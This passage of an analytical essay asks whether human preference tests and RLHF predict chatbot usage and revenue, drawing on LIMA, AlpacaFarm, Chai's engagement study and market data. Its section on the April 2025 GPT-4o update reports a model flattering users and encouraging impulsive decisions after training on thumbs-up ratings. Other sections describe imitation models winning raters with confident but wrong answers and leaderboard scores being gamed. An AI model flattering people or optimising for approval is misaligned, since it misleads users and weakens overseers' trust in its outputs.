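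Zhou and colleagues then showed crowd workers LIMA's answers to 300 prompts, each beside another model's answer. The workers judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than the same base model trained on 52,000 lower-quality examples. Adding 30 written conversations to its training data made LIMA much better at holding a dialogue.

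"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use. If this is right, a few good demonstrations could do much of what human feedback does.

LIMA is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can achieve a lot, but it doesn't isolate the value of human feedback. Its base model differed from text-davinci-003's, so better pretraining might explain LIMA's wins. The 65% figure for LIMA against text-davinci-003 also counts ties in LIMA's favor. In the same evaluation, GPT-4 beat LIMA outright 57% of the time. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Different people wrote the training prompts, but the two groups had discussed the work enough to share some assumptions.

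The safety results matter more to a product, because a free service that gains a million users in five days will attract many malicious prompts. LIMA responded safely to six of the ten malicious prompts that Zhou and colleagues tried. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with harmful requests, so more might have helped. Still, Habryka expected this kind of failure from imitation.

Later work supports only part of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that a model picks up the style and format of a task from about 100 examples, but its performance on mathematics and multi-step reasoning keeps improving with more examples, following a power law. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measured how much extra information a model needs to perform a task well. A model with only pretraining could need megabytes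 or gigabytes, while a post-trained model needed less than a kilobyte, roughly a long paragraph that a consumer could type. These results do not show how much of the change comes from human feedback and how much from demonstrations.

### Winning raters over with style

The weakness of LIMA's evidence became clearer within days. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models of 1.5B to 13B parameters to copy ChatGPT, using its answers collected from public websites and chat servers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

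However, the copies did no better than their base models on tests of knowledge and programming, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organized answers. In one example, ChatGPT and the copy both compared two machine-learning methods using an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the copy's was completely wrong. Workers without expertise, or without time to check, could easily miss the difference.

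Gudibande and colleagues also found that training on more of ChatGPT's answers barely changed the ratings, while starting from a larger base model raised them steadily. Copying did work for a narrow task. A copy trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions approached ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions.

Gudibande and colleagues' results fit Christiano's view that the underlying model matters most. They trained a weak base model to copy a strong one, whereas Christiano was talking about training the same strong model on good conversations, so their results don't refute him.

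If crowd workers rate a 13B imitation of ChatGPT level with the original, a small model's success in a preference test may show only that it has learned to write like an assistant, which makes win rates a weaker leading indicator of commercial value. Style probably accounted for some of the 1.3B InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3, although its labelers were screened contractors and following instructions is a real benefit to users. Buyers who use a model every day will find wrong answers that raters never check, so style probably matters less for retention than for preference tests.

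### The same model with and without human feedback

A fair test of the disagreement between Christiano and Habryka would compare a base model given good supervised fine-tuning with a copy that also had human-feedback training. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) came close to this test. People preferred Meta's 7B LLaMA model to text-davinci-003 about 7% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples raised that figure to 44%, and adding reinforcement learning with 10,000 human comparisons raised it to 55%.

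In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, supervised training raised the log-odds of winning by 2.35 and reinforcement learning added 0.44, about a sixth of the total gain. The same calculation for the 175B InstructGPT attributes 59% of the gain over plain GPT-3 to reinforcement learning, though those win rates were not very consistent with one another. One likely reason for the difference is that Dubois and colleagues used the Alpaca dataset, whose answers were written by a feedback-trained OpenAI model. Their supervised model was therefore already copying some of what labelers had taught another model. Imitation becomes a much better substitute for human feedback once feedback-trained models exist, but OpenAI had fewer such answers to copy when it was building its first versions.

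Other direct comparisons showed smaller or less certain gains than the InstructGPT paper did. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), human raters judging helpfulness preferred the feedback-trained model 44% of the time and its supervised predecessor 30% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases.

| Comparison | Result | Log-odds gap | Equivalent win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
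| Ouyang and colleagues, 175B | 73.4% in direct comparison | 1.02 | 73% |
| Dubois and colleagues, 7B | 44% to 55% against text-davinci-003 | 0.44 | 61% |
| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* | 44% to 30%, rest tied | 0.38 | 59% |

The last row excludes ties, which makes the gain look larger than it would to users. The middle row relies on a comparison with a third model to predict the result of a direct one, and for InstructGPT that prediction was wrong.

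A more recent comparison found less benefit from preference training. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compared a model that had only supervised fine-tuning with one that also had direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a reward model. Human assessors preferred each version to an untuned baseline by a wide margin. They chose the version with preference training somewhat more often than the other, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would appear about one time in six. The test used 148 prompts, so it could have missed a modest real gain. Preference training also seemed to make some answers worse.

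Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes five rounds of human-feedback training after supervised fine-tuning. Meta's reward models scored the chatbot above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety only after the third round. This evidence is biased because Meta had trained the chatbot to score well on those same reward models. With GPT-4 as judge, the final version won more than 60% of comparisons with ChatGPT. Human raters compared the 70B model with ChatGPT on a different set of about 4,000 prompts, and it won 36%, tied 31.5% and lost the rest, which is close to even. The human test included no programming or reasoning prompts.

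Although Meta's measurements are uninformative, its choice to spend five rounds on human feedback is useful evidence. Meta had plenty of supervised data and a strong base model, yet evidently thought the technique worth the money. However, it made that choice after ChatGPT's success and may partly have been copying it. The choice fits Christiano's prediction that others would adopt the technique once it mattered commercially, but doesn't show that they would have done so without ChatGPT.

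### How much credit human feedback can have

Estimating each cause's share of ChatGPT's success by imagining ChatGPT without it gives strange answers, because the causes depended on one another. Without GPT-3.5, ChatGPT would have been a weaker chatbot, perhaps like BlenderBot 3. Without the free web page, GPT-3.5 would have stayed a tool for developers. Without any training to follow requests, most visitors would have given up, because Ye and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 often produced no usable answer unless the prompt ended with a word such as "Answer". Removing any one of these might have lost ChatGPT most of its audience, so each could be given most of the credit, and the shares would add up to far more than 100%.

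A more useful question is how many users ChatGPT would have lost if OpenAI had kept everything else and replaced reinforcement learning with good supervised fine-tuning. Nobody ran that experiment on the public. A rough answer is possible by assuming that the log-odds gap between two models in a preference test also changes the log-odds that a tester uses the model daily. The pilot's daily rate of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.20. Subtracting the smallest and largest gaps in the table gives

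σ(−2.20 − 0.38) ≈ 7%

σ(−2.20 − 1.02) ≈ 4%

On this assumption, ChatGPT would have lost between 30% and 60% of its daily users if reinforcement learning had been replaced, a range that overlaps with Habryka's estimate of at least half. In a group of 50, that loss would have meant two to four daily users instead of five, a difference OpenAI could not have detected.

The assumption probably overstates the loss. Users normally see a single answer, so they would notice the gap less than labelers do, and Schulman believed that careful supervised rounds could have come pretty close. But the loss could also be larger. A chatbot with more offensive answers might have caused a scandal that forced OpenAI to close it. A product that spreads by word of mouth can also lose disproportionately many users when its quality drops, because each lost user would have brought in others.

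It seems reasonable to estimate that ChatGPT would have had between a tenth and a half fewer early users without reinforcement learning, though the evidence is thin. Christiano was probably right that it would still have been a hit. But even a tenth of its users would have been worth far more than the labelers' wages, so Habryka had good reason to say that the technique mattered commercially.

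## Tests of whether preference predicts use and revenue, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's 50 testers were too few to show whether a gap in a preference test predicts a difference in how often people use a product. Chai Research was much better placed to test this because its chat app had millions of daily users, and in March 2023 it published a series of experiments on them.

### Replies chosen to keep people talking

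Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open 6B base model, on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. On the app, it played friends, mentors and fictional characters. The model wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a reward model, usually a 124M version of GPT-2, chose the one the user saw. This method, best-of-n with n = 4, used human feedback without changing the chatbot's parameters.

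Chai took its labels from what users did instead of hiring labelers. A reply counted as good if the user kept sending messages after it and bad if the conversation soon ended. Users could also press a button to get a different reply, which marked the first one as bad. The app also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. The researchers collected 50 million partial conversations this way.

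They then ran A/B tests, giving some users the plain chatbot and others the same chatbot with a reward model, and compared the average number of messages a user sent per conversation. Most tests lasted about 12 hours. For the most promising reward models, they followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days to measure retention.

More data helped at a steady but slowing rate. Across training sets from 62,000 to 24 million rows, where a row is one reply with the conversation before it, the researchers fitted

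gain in conversation length (%) ≈ 11.4 × log₁₀(rows) − 50.3

Ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points, and doubling the data added 3.4. The formula gives a gain of 4% at the small end of the data range and 34% at the large end, but the measured gain at 24 million rows was about 50%. Most of the difference came from changing how much of the conversation the reward model read. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points. This favored a company with many users and little computing, since it collected the data for free.

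The abstract reports that conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. The 70% figure is doubtful because the largest gain in the reported experiments is 54%, and about 17 points of that came from switching to a different version of the chatbot. The paper is also a draft in which some numbers are still given as "X". A 30-day test supports the retention figure, but the reward model that achieved it lengthened conversations by only 17%.

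| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so a company that used conversation length as its leading indicator would have chosen the worst of the three for retention. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so the ranking of the first two rows is probably real, though one more test could change it.

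Asking for a different reply is the closest of these behaviors to a labeler's judgment, because the user has read an answer and would rather have another. A reward model trained on that signal produced twice the retention gain of one trained to prolong the conversation. This is the best evidence from Chai that something like a preference can predict whether people come back. Retention gains also grew over the 30 days in all three groups, so an early measurement would have understated them.

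Explicit ratings did much worse. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, which left the reward model little to learn from. The best model trained on star ratings lengthened conversations by 9.8%, and one trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect. Irvine and colleagues did not test how the star models affected retention, which mattered more than conversation length and on which they might have done better.

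Preference tests leave out response speed and the amount of text a chatbot must generate. When the researchers delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. Choosing among 16 candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by about 14%, but the chatbot had to write four times as much text, so the researchers kept four as a compromise.

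The gain in conversation length also varied between tests, with the same small reward model producing 28% in one experiment and 37% in the next, although the stated margins of error were only one to three points. Irvine and colleagues warned that users change with the time of day and the season, and compared only groups from the same test. The margin of error on a single A/B result is therefore probably too narrow for an outsider to rely on.

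The experiments are far from a general test of human-feedback training. The company studied its own product and had an interest in a good result. It did not publish the retention rates, so the absolute gain is unknown. If 10 in 100 users of the plain chatbot were still there on day 30, a 30% gain would mean 13. Its users wanted entertainment, for which time spent is a more reasonable measure than for help with a tax form. Users did not compare chatbots side by side, so the results don't show what win rate corresponds to a 30% gain in retention. The results also don't cover payment.

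### A popular update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, preference data and A/B tests on a far larger product, ChatGPT, led OpenAI to make a mistake. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

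OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. The company combined several rewards during reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

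Before releasing the new model, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests and an A/B test on a small number of users. The A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the model. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process. It relied on the test results and released the model despite the testers' concerns.

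OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs-up data and then counted thumbs-ups as evidence that the training had worked. This weakness in the design is another case of the over-optimization problem, with users in place of a panel of labelers. Fresh ratings would reveal a reward model's mistakes, but not a bias that the raters share, such as a taste for flattery.

OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so nobody knows whether users would have stayed longer or drifted away, or whether the preference signal would have predicted revenue. The episode does show that a company may refuse to sell a model that does well with users, which a forecaster who had seen only the A/B results would have missed. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over bad behavior even when the A/B tests look good, which makes user preference a weaker guide to what reaches the market.

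### Llama 4 and the public ranking

Most outsiders never see a company's A/B tests, and from 2023 many relied on a public ranking instead. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores on an Elo-like scale. The method is the same as in the 2020 preference test, except that the raters are volunteers who write their own prompts, so they don't have to judge on someone else's behalf.

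In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and advertised that one version, Maverick, had placed second on LMArena, a site that ranks models by visitors' votes. The votes were for an experimental version tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty answers full of emoji and which developers could not download. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its rules. When the site tested the released version, it placed 32nd.

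Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one company. Large developers could test many private versions on the site and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before the Llama 4 release. Developers of closed models also received far more of the visitors' votes and prompts, which they could use for training. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the data, while 83 open models together got less than a third. Singh and colleagues thought some of these faults had built up gradually in what began as an academic project, through design choices and concessions to large providers. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis.

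Picking the best of many scores inflates a result even when the versions are identical. A model with 1,000 votes against equally good opponents has a win rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 Elo points. The highest of 27 such scores will on average lie about two standard errors above the truth:

2.0 × 11 ≈ 22 Elo points, equivalent to a 53% win rate

That error would be enough to move a model several places in a crowded ranking, but further votes would gradually remove it, and chance alone could hardly explain a fall from second place to 32nd. Meta's experimental version probably pleased the site's visitors more. But those visitors weren't the customers, and they had a few seconds to judge answers that a customer might depend on for months.

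In 2020 the researchers who ran the summarization test had little to gain from a misleading win rate. By 2025 a high rank brought publicity and customers, which gave developers a reason to aim for the rank itself. The score therefore became less informative as more people relied on it. For someone using preference as a leading indicator, this is a more serious problem than the noise in any one score.

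### What paying developers chose

Data on paid use offer a different check. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models through one interface and can easily switch between them. It publishes how many tokens each model handles. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses these figures, collected daily from January to April 2025, to examine what happened when a new model appeared.

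Customers adopted good new models quickly, and demand settled within a few weeks. They did not always choose the model with the best score and the lowest price. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Use of Gemini rose fast but remained below Claude's. Fradkin suggested that Claude might be better in ways the benchmark missed, or that brand and close integration with coding tools kept customers loyal. Google also limited how much developers could use its free early version, so preference may not explain the whole gap.

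*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) followed the market through December 2025 and added data on companies that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. No model led in every kind of work. The best-selling models also changed constantly, and none of the ten most used in December, which handled about 60% of all tokens, had existed in February. Win rates from the spring would therefore have been little help in predicting which companies were earning money in the autumn.

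Most customers also paid for models weaker than the best available. On an index that combines eight benchmarks, the strongest available model scored above 0.7 in December 2025, while nine tenths of the tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or lower. The average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Developers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search-engine rankings and $0.17 for translation. The value of an improvement that labelers notice thus ranges from almost nothing to a lot, depending on the use.

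Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Their share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25%. If customers had chosen only on benchmark scores and price, open models would have taken nearly all tokens. Customers may have valued qualities that benchmarks miss and that human raters might have noticed. The studies did not compare sales with human votes, so they don't show whether preference scores would have predicted demand better than benchmarks did.

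Neither the OpenRouter data nor the Azure data includes consumers who use ChatGPT directly. OpenRouter's customers tend to be young software companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of its recent tokens. Azure offered mainly OpenAI's closed models during the period studied.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how demand responds to price, which bears on the old argument for small models. When one seller of an open model charged 1% less than another seller of the same model, it sold about 1.1% more tokens. At that rate, a seller who halved the price would sell 2.16 times as many tokens and earn 8% more revenue. But the standard error was 0.22, so the true figure could easily be below 1%, in which case a price cut would reduce revenue. Much of the gain also comes from other sellers. Demand across the whole market responds less to price, and they concluded that cheaper tokens would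 not raise total spending in the short run.

If demand across the whole market in 2022 had had a price elasticity of 0.5, moving every customer from Davinci to a small model at a fiftieth of the price would have increased use about sevenfold and cut OpenAI's revenue by 86%. Over longer periods, according to the later version of the study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, the price of a given level of ability fell roughly a thousandfold, yet spending on models grew enormously. New uses and better models arrived in the same years, so nobody can say how much of that growth came from lower prices.

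### More code, fewer extra releases

Researchers can trace gains from AI further in programming than in other uses, because software leaves records at each stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured these stages in a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

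A simple calculation shows how 180% can become 30%. Suppose that writing code takes a share c of the work behind a release, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Output then grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − c + c / 2.8)

For the factor to be 1.3, c must be about 36%. The other 64% would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. Even if writing the code took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. This explanation fits the numbers, but the true one may be more complicated. The 180% is also a maximum, so the typical loss between the two stages may be smaller.

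The next stage depends on people outside the firm. A developer can publish 30% more programs, but users don't have more time to run them. Business customers may face a similar limit. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed corporate executives and found that they perceived larger productivity gains than could be measured.

Gains do not always shrink from one step to the next. One of Chai's reward models lengthened conversations by 3.6% and raised retention by 24.7%. Conversation length was a poor early measure because it missed most of what users liked. In the coding study, the early measure captured a real part of the work, but the rest of the work limited the overall gain. Discounting every early gain by a fixed fraction would have been wrong in both cases.

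The seller of a model is also paid at an early stage, although the path from a labeler's preference to a payment was supposed to run through the user's benefit. A company that buys tokens for a coding agent pays when the agent writes the code, whether or not the software is ever released. OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue can therefore grow with the 180% for some time, even if customers' own results grow with the 30%. How long this lasts depends on when customers start to check those results.

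### Ten billion dollars in a quarter

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, about 360 times its revenue for all of 2022 and almost 50% more than in the second quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, attributed the quarterly rise to new models, steep price cuts and a greater focus on agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

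AI companies often quote annualized revenue, which projects revenue from a recent period over a full year. OpenAI calculates its figure by adding income from current subscriptions to a forecast of how much customers will use its products, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

| Date | OpenAI's annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $1.6 billion |
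| Mid-2024 | $3.4 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion |

The first two figures come from Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*.

Business customers doubled their spending during the third quarter, reaching about half of OpenAI's revenue, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), which cited Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. If growth was steady through the quarter, annualized revenue rose from about $30 billion to $50 billion and annualized business revenue from $12.5 billion to $25 billion, so businesses accounted for roughly three fifths of the increase. The other half of revenue came mainly from consumers, and OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users.

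Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion for the quarter, so the company spent more than two dollars for each dollar it took in. Anthropic reported $16.96 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $567 million. The revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic includes all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

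Much of the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic has been over programmers and businesses. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets early in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground with those customers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI also had trouble keeping subscribers.

The autumn provided a rough test of whether users' opinions are reflected in sales. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed flat for two months and was about 20% below the company's expectations, which implies a target of around $62 billion. People close to the company partly blamed the reception of its newest model. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred a rival from Anthropic for coding, but admired how well it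 operated a computer.

Poor opinions of GPT-6.2 coincided with flat revenue, which is consistent with preference being a leading indicator. But OpenAI introduced the model in November, so it can't explain why revenue also failed to grow in October. The price cuts that had won customers in the summer may also have reduced revenue per customer, and Google was taking market share with a new model by late November. The claim that GPT-6.2 caused the flat revenue came from anonymous sources after the fact, when it is easy to find a plausible explanation for a bad quarter.

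### Why win rates reveal less about agents

The preference tests of 2020 to 2022 suited products that gave one short answer to one short request. A labeler could read two summaries in a couple of minutes and say which was better. An agent may work on a program for hours, and the customer cares whether the program runs. Few labelers could judge that by reading the code, but a computer can often check it automatically. Anthropic's early experiments had already suggested that human comparisons add little where answers are either right or wrong.

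Small differences also build up over a long task. Suppose that agent A gets each step right 99.5% of the time, agent B gets it right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the job. Over 100 steps,

A finishes 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61% of jobs

B finishes 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of jobs

A labeler who compared the two agents one step at a time would find them equally good in more than 98% of cases. With ties split evenly, A's win rate would be 50.25%, too close to 50% for any affordable preference test to detect a difference. Yet a customer would get about 65% more finished work from A. Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, so the true gap would usually be smaller, but a short comparison would still miss most of it.

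Conversely, an agent that explains its work in a friendly, tidy way may win votes while leaving the same bugs. Crowd workers made that kind of mistake on single answers when they rated weak imitations of ChatGPT about as good as the original, and hours of an agent's work are harder to check.

Businesses also choose differently from labelers. A firm's engineers may try several agents on their own code, and its managers then weigh price, security and fit with existing tools. Among Azure's customers, more than half used a single model in any given month, and most of the others gave one model over 90% of their use. Because one model gets nearly all of such a customer's use, a modest lead in preference could produce a large difference in revenue or none.

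Other simple scores have similar limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to an OpenAI proposal to measure AI progress by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan argued that such a score misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan was writing about safety limits, but the objection also applies to forecasting sales. Labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, even though GPT-3 predicted text far better than InstructGPT's base model.
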